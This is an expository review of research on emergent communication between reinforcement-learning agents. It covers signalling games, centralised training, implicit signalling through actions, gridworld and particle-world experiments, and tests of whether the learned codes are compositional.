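# Emergent communication between reinforcement-learning agents: whether the signals mean anything, and how hiding information makes agents signal through their actions

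## What it takes for trained agents to communicate

Emergent communication is communication that artificial agents develop while learning to do a task together, without a designer specifying what any signal means. Researchers mostly study it in small simulated worlds, such as a grid of squares or a flat plane with moving particles. They put two or more learning programs (the agents) into the world and reward them for a result that no agent can reliably achieve alone. According to Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, communication is emergent if the symbols have no meaning or rules of use at the start of a simulation and acquire both through play.

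In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis used a simple game between a sender and a receiver to explain how signals could get their meaning by convention. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a review of 181 publications, traces the computer-science work to that game. It dates the surge in this work to between 2016 and 2018, when researchers turned to agents that learn by reinforcement.

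In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed so far into a choice of action. Training adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high reward more likely, with the aim of maximizing the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it has to try different ones, which is why agents act partly at random early in training.

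### The game with several agents

The standard description of a cooperative task with several agents is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which Amato (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. The task has a set of global states, each covering everything true of the environment at one moment, including what no single agent sees. Each agent has its own actions, and the current state and all the agents' actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives a private observation, and the team receives one shared reward. An agent's policy can use only its own history of observations and actions.

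Partial observability means that each agent receives only part of the global state. In the worst case, planning under this condition takes time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the problem. The problem is much easier if every agent sees everything, because a planner can work out the best joint action for each state and give each agent its part.

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and none sees the whole state. At each step in their set-up, an agent picks an environment action, which changes the world, and a message, which other agents observe but which has no direct effect on the world or the reward.

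### Two rooms

A small game shows most of what matters. In each episode, a fair coin flip decides whether the goal is in the left or right room. Agent A sees where the goal is, but agent B does not. A can send B one of two symbols, x or y, before B must choose a room. Both agents get a reward of 1 if B chooses correctly and 0 otherwise.

This is the smallest form of Lewis's signalling game. B succeeds half the time without a symbol, whatever rule it follows. Receiving one symbol lets B succeed every time, but only if its rule is compatible with A's. A and B each have four deterministic rules, which makes 16 pairs. The table gives the success rate of each pair.

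| A's rule | B: x→left, y→right | B: x→right, y→left | B: always left | B: always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left→x, right→y | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| left→y, right→x | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| always x | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| always y | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs are perfect, and swapping x and y throughout turns one into the other. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, keeps Lewis's term "signalling system" for a perfect pair and calls the meaning of its signals purely conventional. A more general term is "protocol", meaning the learned pairing of situations with signals and of signals with responses.

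So a signal can be both informative and arbitrary. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, measures the information a signal carries about a state as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the state's probability given the signal to its probability beforehand. Under the first perfect pair, x raises the probability of "left" from ½ to 1, so it carries log₂(1/½) = 1 bit. The signal also carries one bit under the mirror-image pair. It is grounded, meaning that it is reliably tied to something in the agents' world and not just to other signals. It is also arbitrary because another form would have worked equally well, as with most human words. *Convention for One* (2026) similarly presents Lewis's point that conventions could have been different, because coordination problems always have more than one solution. Being grounded in this way does not settle whether a signal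 has meaning in the philosopher's sense.

The agents can reach one of the two good pairs by reinforcing choices that happen to succeed. Freeborn describes the simplest learner with urns. A has an urn for each room, holding one x ball and one y ball. B has an urn for each symbol, holding one "left" ball and one "right" ball. Each agent draws from the urn that matches what it has just observed, and after a success each adds another ball of the kind it drew to that urn. Suppose the goal is on the left, A draws x and B draws "left". A will then send x for "left" with probability ⅔ instead of ½, and B will answer x with "left" with probability ⅔. Later successes tend to strengthen this chance preference.

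This works well when the rooms are equally likely. Skyrms reports that almost every starting point leads to a signalling system in a standard model of evolution, which can also be read as a limiting case of reinforcement learning. Learning to signal works less well when one room is more likely than the other. If the goal is on the left 90% of the time, B already earns 0.9 on average by always going left. Skyrms shows in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that populations can then settle into a state where senders ignore the room and receivers ignore the symbol, because neither side gains by changing alone. Foerster and colleagues describe the same problem for neural networks. A useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already acts on it properly, and otherwise the sender learns to stop sending it.

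Two rooms are too few for a message to have parts. With a second floor, the building has four rooms, and A can send two symbols in a row. There are 24 ways to pair the four rooms one to one with the four possible messages. In 8 of these codes, one position in the message always gives the floor and the other always gives the side. These codes are compositional, which means that the meaning of the whole message is built from the meanings of reusable parts. In the other 16, B needs both symbols to work out the floor alone, or both to work out the side alone. All 24 codes earn full reward with a matching B, so nothing in this task favours the compositional ones. Even if A's code is compositional, B may not interpret the parts separately. Freeborn points out that the receiver in standard models learns a separate response to each whole message, so when one part is missing, the information in the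 other part is lost too.

### What the training program sees and the agents do not

Partial observability limits the information agents have when they act, but the training algorithm can still use more. Much of the work in this area uses centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use any available information, including the global state and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined this idea formally, and counts as centralised any information used in learning that the agents will lack later.

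The usual method is to train with a central critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Training uses these estimates to correct the policy (the "actor"). In a simple version, the critic computes a value from all the agents' histories and actions, and each update uses that value to make agent i's action more or less likely given agent i's own history. The policy still takes only agent i's own history as input, and the critic is not used after training.

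A critic can't store in B's policy a fact that changes with every episode, such as the goal's location. Suppose the two rooms have no symbols and the critic sees the goal. The critic's estimates push B towards going left when the goal is on the left, and towards going right when it is on the right. B's input is identical in both cases, so the pushes cancel on average and B still succeeds half the time. The critic can help A and B settle on a convention, because a convention stays the same from one episode to the next.

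In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), Lowe, Wu and colleagues trained a speaker that saw the colour of the correct landmark and a listener that saw three landmarks but didn't know which one to go to. Under several methods without a central critic, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. With a central critic, the listener reached the target 84.0% of the time. Lowe and colleagues hypothesise that, without a central critic, the speaker is penalised for a correct symbol whenever the listener goes the wrong way.

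Foerster and colleagues went further and passed the error signal back through the channel during training, from the receiver's network into the sender's. The messages were continuous numbers while the agents learned and single bits afterwards. One of their tests was a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, can leave a message only through a light switch, and must announce when all have been there. With four agents, separate networks that learned from reward alone did no better than agents with no channel. But passing the error signal back makes the method less useful for studying how separate agents could arrive at a code because, as Lazaridou and Baroni observe, a continuous channel effectively turns the agents into one large network.

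### Hiding the goal, the channel or the partner

A designer can hide three things from an agent when it acts: the information the task depends on, the message channel, and the view of the other agents. Hiding each one has a quite different effect.

A signal is useful only when one agent sees something that another needs. If B can also see the goal, it succeeds every time without A's symbol, and if A can't see the goal either, it has no information to send. The benefit is also limited by how often B would succeed without the signal. When the two rooms are equally likely, B guesses correctly half the time, so a signal can raise its success rate by at most 0.5. When the odds are 90 to 10, B can succeed 90% of the time by always choosing the likelier room, so a signal can add at most 0.1.

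An explicit channel is a route reserved for messages, which affect the world only through whoever reads them. When messages also don't reduce the sender's payoff, economists call them cheap talk. If the goal is hidden from B again and there is no explicit channel, B may still see A take a first step, left or right, and that step can carry the bit. This is implicit communication, in which information passes through ordinary actions or positions that another agent observes. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a toy game of this kind. Two players each hold a private card, the second sees the first one's action, and the pair can earn the top reward only if the first player's actions encode its card.

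*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) explains how an agent can interpret another's actions using Bayes' rule. When A takes a step, B considers how probable that step would have been under each location of the goal. If A always steps towards the goal, B can tell where the goal is from a single step. But if A is still exploring and picks a step at random one time in five, the same observation leaves B only 90% sure. The exploration that A needs in order to learn therefore makes its actions less informative.

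Steps also take time or energy, or leave the agent in a worse position. Suppose every signalling step reduces the team's reward by c. Signalling then earns 1 − c and guessing earns ½ on average, so signalling is better whenever c is below ½. If A can stand still for one room and step for the other, A loses c only half the time. The average reward is then 1 − c/2, so signalling is better whenever c is below 1. Skyrms gets the same threshold for a game in which only one of two symbols reduces the reward, and suggests interpreting the other as silence.

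Penalties on some signals also make the choice of code less arbitrary. Suppose a step towards the goal carries no penalty, because A is heading there anyway, and a step away reduces the reward by 0.3. The code "A walks to where the goal is" earns 1 and the reverse code earns 0.7. The worse code can still survive, because if A alone switches to stepping towards the goal, B goes to the wrong room every time. Skyrms found the same in a version where each symbol carried a penalty in one state but not in the other.

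A would take the free step towards the goal whether or not B was watching, so B's success doesn't show that A learned to signal. Experimenters therefore have to tell deliberate signals from the by-products of ordinary behaviour. The receiver has to do the same, which Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identifies as a standing weakness of implicit communication.

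Finally, if B also cannot see A and there is no channel between them, B can do no better than a coin toss, however good the training was. This holds only if A leaves no trace in anything else B observes. Wittner compares such traces to the pheromones that ants leave in their surroundings to coordinate. A door that A leaves open could also carry information to B.

### Partners who have not trained together

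Testing A and B with the partner they trained with is called self-play. Cross-play pairs an A from one training run with a B from another. If runs settle on the two conventions equally often, half of these pairs succeed every time and half fail every time. The average is ½, the same as B gets with no signal. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a similar example, in which robots that learn to swerve left or right crash half the time when they meet a robot from another run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) attributes this failure to symmetry, because new partners have no good way to choose between options that differ only in their labels.

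With a stranger, then, an action that needs no shared convention can work better than a signal that needs one, even if the action loses some reward. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that had a written description of the game but no training on it. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She can switch a light on or off at no loss, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Partners who share a convention get 10 from the light. Strangers who guess from it average 0, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Most of the models did badly. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, consistently used "light on" for the cat, but GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean the dog, and each described its own reading as the natural one. Two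 smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall.

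## Directing a partner through a gridworld with one symbol

In the two-room game, B makes one choice. In *Learning to cooperate* (Kajić, Aygün and Precup, 2020), the receiver instead makes a series of moves to reach a goal. The world is a five-by-five grid, and walls block some squares in most layouts. At the start of each episode, the environment puts the goal on a random free square. The sender sees the goal but not the receiver, and its only action is to pick one symbol. The receiver starts on the centre square and moves one square at a time. It sees its own position and the symbol throughout the episode, but not the goal.

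Both agents get a reward of 1 if the receiver reaches the goal. After the first step, the episode has a fixed chance of ending at each step, and both agents get 0 if it ends before the receiver reaches the goal. Episodes last about 3, 5 or 10 steps on average, depending on the experiment, so the receiver often loses the reward by taking an indirect route.

The sender is a contextual bandit, a learner that makes one choice per episode and estimates the reward of each option in each situation. Its input is a row of 25 numbers, one per square, with a 1 for the goal's square and 0 for the rest (a one-hot encoding). The receiver uses Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring. Its input joins one-hot encodings of its own position and the symbol. It has no memory, so it can't tell whether it has been on a square before. The two networks are separate and share only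 the reward, with no error signal passing between them.

Kajić and colleagues trained each pair for 20 million steps in one of five layouts, called Pong, Four room, Two room, Flower and Empty room. They compared the pairs with two baselines. In one, the sender emitted random symbols, so the receiver's best policy was to search the whole grid. In the other, a single Q-learning agent saw the goal directly. Trained pairs came close to the highest return possible and did about as well as the single agent. Except in the Empty room, the pairs often learned faster than the single agent. Kajić and colleagues suspect this was only because the single agent's network was less well tuned.

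### Why eight symbols are enough for 24 squares

With M senders and N symbols each, the receiver can get C = N^M different messages, a number Kajić and colleagues call the capacity of the channel. A capacity of 16 can mean one sender with 16 symbols, two senders with 4 each or four senders with 2 each. These arrangements differ in how easy they are to learn. Barrett (2009), in *The Evolution of Coding in Signaling Games*, compared the same three using urn learners and 16 equally likely states. After 20,000 plays, four senders averaged 58% success and the single sender 45%. After a million plays, the single sender was slightly ahead, at 88% against 87%.

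In the gridworld, returns rose with each added message and then levelled off, at about 4 messages in Pong and 8 or 9 in the other layouts. The Empty room has 24 possible goals, so naming each one would take 24 messages. Far fewer are enough because the episode ends when the receiver steps on the goal. The receiver therefore doesn't need to know where to stop, and one symbol can cover every square along a shortest route.

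In the Empty room, eight squares lie exactly two steps from the centre. A shortest route passes through only one of them, so the sender needs at least eight routes to reach every square, and eight well-chosen routes cover all 24. In Pong, the walls leave only four routes for the sender to signal. The table gives the best possible success rate in the Empty room if every step after the first has a 20% chance of ending the episode.

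| Messages | What each message covers | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a walk over all 24 squares | 21% |
| 2 | a walk over 12 squares | 39% |
| 4 | a walk over 6 squares | 61% |
| 8 | the squares on one shortest route | 73% |
| 24 | a single square | 73% |

The first row also shows the best a receiver can do with random symbols. Using more than eight messages doesn't help, because with eight the receiver already takes a shortest path every time.

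This differs from the standard Lewis game, where each state needs its own response, so every missing term lowers the maximum success rate. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, found that with four states and three terms, 199 of 200 runs approached the maximum of 3/4. Spare terms helped. With three states, 12% of runs failed to reach a perfect code when there were three terms, 1.5% when there were four, and none when there were five. But in Pong, returns fell when there were more than five messages, so the benefit of spare terms doesn't carry over to every learner and task.

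Walls can also make up for a small vocabulary by ruling out many of the wrong turns. Kajić and colleagues counted the shortest paths from the centre to every goal and found 14 in Pong and 64 in the Empty room. With only three or four messages, pairs came closer to the maximum in layouts with fewer such paths (a correlation of 0.42).

### Reading the map of messages

Kajić and colleagues probed the two networks separately to find out how each used the symbols. They switched off the sender's random exploration, gave it every possible goal in turn, and coloured each square by the symbol the sender chose when the goal was there. For each symbol, they then drew an arrow on every square to show the move with the receiver's highest estimated value. Following the arrows from the centre gives the path that the symbol produces.

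The coloured squares mostly formed connected regions. With three symbols in Pong, one symbol covered everything left of the centre. With four symbols in the Four room layout, each covered a room, so one of them could be read as "upper left room". In the Empty room, four symbols divided the grid into equal areas, and the receiver swept through the area its symbol indicated, visiting each square once. With nine symbols, most covered the goals along one shortest path, and a few covered a single square.

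In Pong with three symbols, the symbol for "left" sends the receiver into a corridor that runs both up and down. The receiver has no memory, so it can't try one end and then return for the other. Back at the junction, it sees the same position and the same symbol and makes the same move. It reaches the other end only through random exploration.

These maps are good evidence that the code is grounded, because the symbol depends on where the goal is and changing the symbol changes the walk. The maps don't show whether a symbol names a place or gives an instruction. "The goal is in the upper left room" and "go up and left, then search" both fit the same colours and arrows, because every walk starts from the same square.

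The fixed start also keeps the code small. If the receiver could start anywhere in the Empty room, two neighbouring squares could still share a symbol, because the receiver can pass through the nearer one on its way to the other. But no three squares could share one, because from at least one of them, no shortest route passes through both of the others. The sender would then need 13 symbols instead of 8 to cover the 25 squares.

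The design also fixes which agent sends and which one walks, so they never have to work out who should inform whom. The sender receives the goal's location as a one-hot vector, so it doesn't have to find the goal in an image. But one-hot vectors contain no information about which squares are neighbours. This supports Kajić and colleagues' reading that the connected regions come from the task and the way the receiver moves through the grid.

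### Do two senders make a language with parts?

In the experiments with several senders, each sender sees the goal but not the others' symbols. In an example from Kajić and colleagues, two senders in Pong had two symbols each. One sender's symbols distinguished up from down, and the other's distinguished left from right. The receiver therefore got something like "up" and "left", which the researchers describe as a basic compositional structure.

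It is compositional in a limited sense. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) calls a protocol trivially compositional if the meaning of the whole is just the overlap of the meanings of its parts. "Up" and "left" combine this way, but "good cook" doesn't, because a good cook is not simply someone who is good and a cook.

Even for the trivial kind, the evidence is weaker than the maps suggest. Pong has four routes, and two senders with two symbols each have four combinations. If every route gets its own combination, each sender must split the routes into two pairs, and the senders must split them differently. Any perfect code therefore makes the senders look coordinated, but only a third of perfect codes use the two axes, as in the four-room building. In the rest, one sender separates one diagonal pair of routes from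 the other. Kajić and colleagues show maps from five selected experiments and don't report how often the axes appeared. In about three quarters of runs in Barrett's 2009 simulations, senders who couldn't see each other's signals learned coordinated splits of four states that had no spatial arrangement.

The receiver may also treat each pair of symbols as a unit, as the standard urn receiver does. Freeborn describes a test for this, devised by the philosopher Travis LaCroix, in which one sender replaces one of its two symbols with a new one. A receiver that interprets each symbol separately then loses half a bit on average, while the urn receiver loses about one bit. Nobody ran this test on the gridworld agents, but Kajić and colleagues' receiver may do better than the urn receiver because its network takes each sender's symbol as a separate input. Freeborn found that a receiver built like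 a very simple neural network lost only about half a bit.

Kajić and colleagues instead took groups of five senders and replaced one sender's symbol at a time with a random one. Performance dropped by between 28% and 88%, depending on the sender, which shows that the receiver used all five symbols and relied on some much more than others. Performance would also drop if the code had no meaningful parts, so this is not evidence of compositionality. The largest drops are puzzling. Each of the five senders had two symbols, so a single random draw per episode would leave the symbol unchanged half the time and reduce performance by at most 50%. The scrambling must have been harsher, perhaps with a new draw at every step.

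A stronger test is to leave some combinations out of training and see whether the receiver can interpret messages about them. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports that a language is very likely to pass such a test if each position in its messages carries one property independently of the rest. Kajić and colleagues trained on every goal, but Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, held out combinations in a different task. Senders watched parts of a video of a ball on a ramp, and a receiver had to compare two balls for bounciness and friction. With three or four senders, every run produced a code in which each position carried almost only one property. With four, accuracy on unseen combinations was 98.3%. When Kaszyński blanked single positions in a two-symbol code, accuracy fell by about 15 points if the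 position carried the relevant property and by less than 3 points if it didn't.

A single sender with a longer message produced such a code in only 35% of runs. Kaszyński treats this as a comparison at equal capacity, but the four senders sent eight symbols in total, two each, while the single sender sent four. The training also replaced all the receivers at regular intervals, which favours codes that a newcomer can learn easily. So several senders can arrive at a compositional code, at least when the receivers are regularly replaced. It is still unclear whether Kajić and colleagues' senders and receiver did so.

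### When asking uses up a move

The gridworld sender can't stay silent, and its symbol doesn't delay the receiver. *Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) instead makes communication compete with movement. The speaker sees the whole maze, including the goal and the listener, and at each step picks one of five symbols, one of which counts as silence. The listener sees either the three squares in front of it or nothing at all. In the main maze, the goal is in one of four corners, the shortest route takes nine steps, and the listener must choose a direction at two junctions. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

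They compared three arrangements. In the first, messages arrived at every step, and sending them didn't reduce the speaker's reward. In the second, each symbol other than silence reduced the speaker's reward, either by a fixed 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 or by an amount that grew during training. In the third, which they call situated communication, the listener got a message only if it stood still for a step to ask for one.

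The maze requires communication. In *Towards Situated Communication in Multi-Step Interactions*, Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022) stopped the agents from communicating, and listeners with no view and no memory never solved the maze. Those with a partial view solved it about a quarter of the time and took close to 100 steps.

When messages were free, speakers sent one at every step. When listeners without memory had to request messages, they asked about 2.06 times per episode if they could see ahead and 9.76 times if they couldn't. A perfect route requires at least 2 and 9 requests, respectively. Listeners that could see ahead asked mostly at junctions and walked the corridors without help.

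The fixed penalties also reduced the number of messages, but few pairs then learned to solve the maze reliably. This is unsurprising, because a speaker that picks among its five symbols at random sends about 80 penalised messages in a 100-step episode. At 0.05 each, it loses 4, while reaching the goal earns only 1. Staying silent earns more reward until the listener has learned to use the symbols, which it can't do if it never receives any. Two requests, by contrast, lengthen a nine-step walk to eleven steps, which lowers the discounted reward by about 2%. A penalty that started at zero and rose later avoided the early failure, but by the time it rose, the pairs had settled on a protocol with many messages and hardly changed it.

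The comparison changes more than the penalty for a message, because the speaker bears that penalty while the listener decides whether to ask. Asking also had a drawback, since listeners that had to ask took slightly longer routes than the others in some mazes.

The symbols were mostly instructions to move, and their meaning could depend on what the listener saw. In one pair with free messages, the same symbol meant "move up" in a corridor and "move right" at a junction. When the agents had memory and messages were free, the speaker might repeat one symbol for the first four steps to announce the next turn. A listener with memory that had to ask kept asking at the junctions, where it could act on the answer immediately, although it could in principle have asked for the goal's location once at the start.

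Kalinowska and colleagues also tried messages sent only at the start, as in Kajić and colleagues' task. Even the best pairs needed 12 steps instead of 9, because their symbol indicated left or right but not top or bottom, even though one symbol out of five is enough to name four corners. With three symbols at the start, the best pair distinguished all four corners, but learning was slow. Kajić and colleagues' receiver had an easier job, since it always knew which square it was on.

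*Generalizing Emergent Communication* (Unger and Bruni, 2020) varied the timing of messages more finely in BabyAI, a gridworld platform with objects, doors and keys. The sender saw the whole grid, while the receiver saw only its own square and the one in front. The sender sent messages of eight symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of eight, at intervals of 1 to 64 steps. Communication helped less as the interval grew. With a message at every step, the common messages meant "turn right" or "move forward". With only one per episode, the most common message made the receiver do a general search, walking until it met a wall, then turning left and continuing around the edge. Eight positions with eight symbols allow almost 17 million messages, and Unger and Bruni found them hard to interpret in all but the simplest environments.

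## Particles that name landmarks, and what they do when they cannot speak

In the gridworlds, the designers assigned signalling and walking to different agents, but in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017), every agent does both. The agents are particles that move around a plane containing a few landmarks. Every agent and landmark has a colour and a shape. Each agent also has a gaze, the point on the plane it is looking at. At every time step, an agent can push itself in some direction, shift its gaze, and either send one of 20 symbols to all the other agents or stay silent.

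Each agent has a private goal with three parts: an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a place, and the agent that should act, which is often a different agent. For example, the red agent's goal might be for the blue agent to go to the green landmark, but the blue agent can't observe this goal. So an agent may be given information about what another agent should do without being given the same information about itself.

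All the agents share one reward. At each step, a go-to goal reduces it by the squared distance between the agent that should move and its destination. A look-at goal reduces it by the squared distance between that agent's gaze and the place it should look at. Moving and speaking also reduce the reward, so it is never above zero. In the main experiments, the agents see the landmarks but not each other, so they can pass on a goal only through symbols.

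The goals always lie on landmarks, but an agent receives its goal as a position, which it can't send as a single symbol. Coordinates would be of little use anyway, because each agent's frame of reference is rotated relative to the others'. Suppose the blue agent's axes have the same origin as the red agent's but are rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. A landmark at (3, 1) for red is then at (1, −3) for blue, and the leftmost landmark for red is the topmost for blue. But a green landmark is green for both agents. The speaker therefore has to learn which landmark lies at the goal and find a symbol for some property that the listener can also see.

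The researchers introduced the private frames for this purpose. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017), a blog post that both researchers co-wrote, describes earlier agents that shared one set of coordinates and invented symbols for "top-most" and "left-most". These symbols worked, but the researchers thought they would cause problems if the geography of the world changed. Private frames still allow some spatial descriptions. Because rotation preserves distances, "the landmark furthest from the other two" would mean the same to every agent, but the agents settled on colours.

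### Training through the physics

Mordatch and Abbeel wrote the whole simulation, including the physics, as a chain of formulas that a computer can differentiate. Collisions are abrupt, so they smoothed them to make this work. After each run, the training algorithm works backwards along the chain (backpropagation) and calculates how a slightly different push or message at any earlier step would have changed the total reward. It then adjusts the policy, using 1,024 randomly generated worlds at a time. OpenAI describes this as reinforcement learning, but it differs from the trial and error used in the two-room game.

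Foerster and colleagues had already passed the error signal back through the message channel. Mordatch and Abbeel pass it back through the movements as well. They chose this over the usual methods because in Q-learning, the size of the function to be learned grows with the square of the vocabulary, while policy-gradient methods, which estimate from samples how to change the policy, give very noisy estimates. With policy-gradient methods, a series of messages also makes it harder to tell which message helped.

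All the agents also run copies of a single network, so they can't develop different dialects. Training only has to match how the network produces messages to how it interprets them.

The particles learn with a lot of help. In *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018) object that their training method works only if the designer knows the dynamics of the world and can differentiate them, and that the agents receive a structured description of the world instead of raw pixels. In Bogin and colleagues' own task, the speaker sends one message, and the listener must then collect, paint or deliver coloured blocks on a five-by-five grid. Both agents see only images, and policy-gradient training failed. Early in training, a speaker sends different messages in similar situations, so the listener has little chance of learning what they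 mean. Training worked better with a speaker whose messages were more consistent from the start. The particles' success is therefore weak evidence that agents learning from reward alone would find a similar code.

The symbols are an obstacle to backpropagation, because choosing one of 20 is a jump, and a jump has no useful derivative. Mordatch and Abbeel got round this with Gumbel-Softmax, a method that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced. Suppose the policy gives symbol i the probability pᵢ. One way to draw a symbol with these probabilities is to add a random number gᵢ to each log pᵢ and take the symbol with the highest total. The random numbers have to come from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. Gumbel-Softmax keeps the random numbers but replaces "take the highest" with a smooth set of weights that add up to 1:

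yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the weights come to selecting a single symbol. Suppose three symbols have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.39, 0.52 and 0.09. At 0.1, they are 0.05, 0.95 and almost 0. Lower temperatures bring the weights closer to a single symbol but make the gradients noisier, so Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Mordatch and Abbeel kept it at 1 throughout.

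So while the agents learn, they exchange blends of symbols like the one in the example, and an agent sends a single symbol only in testing.

### What the symbols came to mean

With communication, the average reward was −0.332 in training and −0.392 in testing. Without it, the figures were −0.919 and −0.920, so about nine tenths of the benefit of communication remained after the change from blends to real symbols. Some of the loss may come from a larger penalty for speaking rather than from misunderstanding. The penalty is the squared length of the message vector, which is 1 for a single symbol but only 0.43 for the blend above.

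Agents without a communication channel went to the middle of the landmarks, as Lowe and colleagues' listener did when it ignored the speaker. The middle is the best guess under a squared-distance penalty, because the average of equally likely positions has the lowest expected squared distance to the target.

The same arithmetic fits some of the agents' behaviour in worlds unlike those they trained in. If two landmarks had the colour in the message, the listener went to the midpoint between them. If two agents sent the listener to different landmarks, it compromised between them. Mordatch and Abbeel call going to the midpoint a very sensible generalization. Doing so minimises the penalty, although it leaves the agent at neither landmark. The agents also coped with extra landmarks in unfamiliar colours by never going to them.

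In worlds with two agents and several landmarks and actions, the agents developed a separate symbol for each landmark colour and each type of action. The researchers label these symbols with English words, such as GOTO and BLUE. A typical message was GOTO followed by a colour. The listener started towards the middle of the landmarks when it received GOTO, then turned towards the correct landmark when the colour arrived.

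Mordatch and Abbeel attribute this order to the time that movement takes. A listener that knows it has to go somewhere can use the first step to get closer to all the landmarks. This is plausible, and a simple test would be to make the listener wait until both symbols have arrived and see whether GOTO still comes first. Mordatch and Abbeel report no such test.

With three agents, the speaker also had to indicate who should act, so the agents developed three more symbols for themselves, different from those for landmarks of the same colours. Messages no longer had a fixed order. One agent might send GOTO, RED, BLUE-AGENT and another RED-AGENT, GREEN, LOOKAT. This is compatible with the explanation about time, because GOTO is less useful to a listener that doesn't yet know whether the message is for it.

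The free order also shows how little grammar the task requires. English uses word order to distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". In the particles' code, the red agent and the red landmark have different names, so the code doesn't need word order to tell them apart. Mordatch and Abbeel compare this to case marking, in which a word's form indicates its role in the sentence. The code is compositional, but only in the sense that Korbak and colleagues call trivial.

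The agents formed no symbols for anything that was clear from context. They had no word for the landmark in worlds with only one landmark, or for the action in worlds with only one type of action. An agent whose goal concerned only itself had nothing to tell the others.

The evidence for this description is mostly typical conversations, along with charts of how often the agents used each symbol. Bogin and colleagues class it as qualitative analysis. The tests in unfamiliar worlds don't provide stronger evidence, because they covered new numbers of agents and distracting landmarks, as *Learning to Communicate and Solve Visual Blocks-World Tasks* (Zhang, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) points out. Mordatch and Abbeel report no test like Kaszyński's, which used held-out combinations of action, colour and agent.

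### The pressures that the researchers added

OpenAI reports that the agents' first codes often lacked the compositional traits that the researchers wanted. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) reported similar trouble in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, with agents that ask and answer questions.

In one early code, which resembled Morse, the agents used a single symbol and varied the gaps between its repetitions. Over five time steps, one symbol and silence can make 2⁵ = 32 patterns, which is plenty for such a small world. The researchers responded by penalising every utterance slightly and rewarding the agents for finishing quickly. This made the messages shorter and the vocabulary larger.

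When the vocabulary was large, the agents began to use one symbol for a whole instruction, such as "red agent, go to blue landmark". The researchers countered this by rewarding the agents for using symbols that were already popular, which pushed them towards using fewer symbols.

The vocabulary reward works by counting. Training keeps a tally of each symbol across all the agents, time steps and worlds in a batch. If symbol k accounts for nₖ of the n symbols sent, its estimated probability is

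p(cₖ) = nₖ / (α + n − 1)

where α is a constant. Each time an agent sends symbol k, the team's reward changes by log p(cₖ). This is a negative number, so it acts as a penalty, and the penalty is smaller for common symbols. Let α be 1 and n be 100. A symbol with 50 uses then changes the reward by log 0.5 = −0.69, a symbol with 5 uses by −3.00, and a symbol with a single use by −4.61. If the agents have two symbols for "blue", they do better to drop the rarer one, and the penalty for the other then shrinks further.

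The idea comes from theories of how words spread among people. Plotkin and Nowak (2001), in *Major Transitions in Language Evolution*, model a population in which a word survives if each person who knows it passes it on to more than one other person on average. In their model, frequent words last and rare ones die out because people hear and remember a limited number of words. The particles have no such limit, so Mordatch and Abbeel made the reward favor common words.

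Agents can have a small vocabulary without combining symbols into sentences, though. A world with three agents, three landmarks and two actions that need a message has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 instructions (an agent that should do nothing needs none), so 20 symbols are enough to give each instruction its own. A compositional code needs only 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 symbols, but uses three per instruction. The table shows the average penalties if all the instructions are equally common and the counts are large.

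| Code | Symbols in use | Penalty per symbol | Penalty per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol for each instruction | 18 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Separate symbols for agent, action and landmark | 8 | 2.06 | 6.19 |

The compositional code has a lower penalty per symbol but more than twice the penalty per instruction. If an agent can send one symbol and then stay silent without penalty, this reward favours the code with a symbol for every instruction, and the penalty for speaking adds to that advantage. The compositional code does better only if the agents talk for equally long under both codes, in which case three symbols from the larger vocabulary would add up to a penalty of 8.67.

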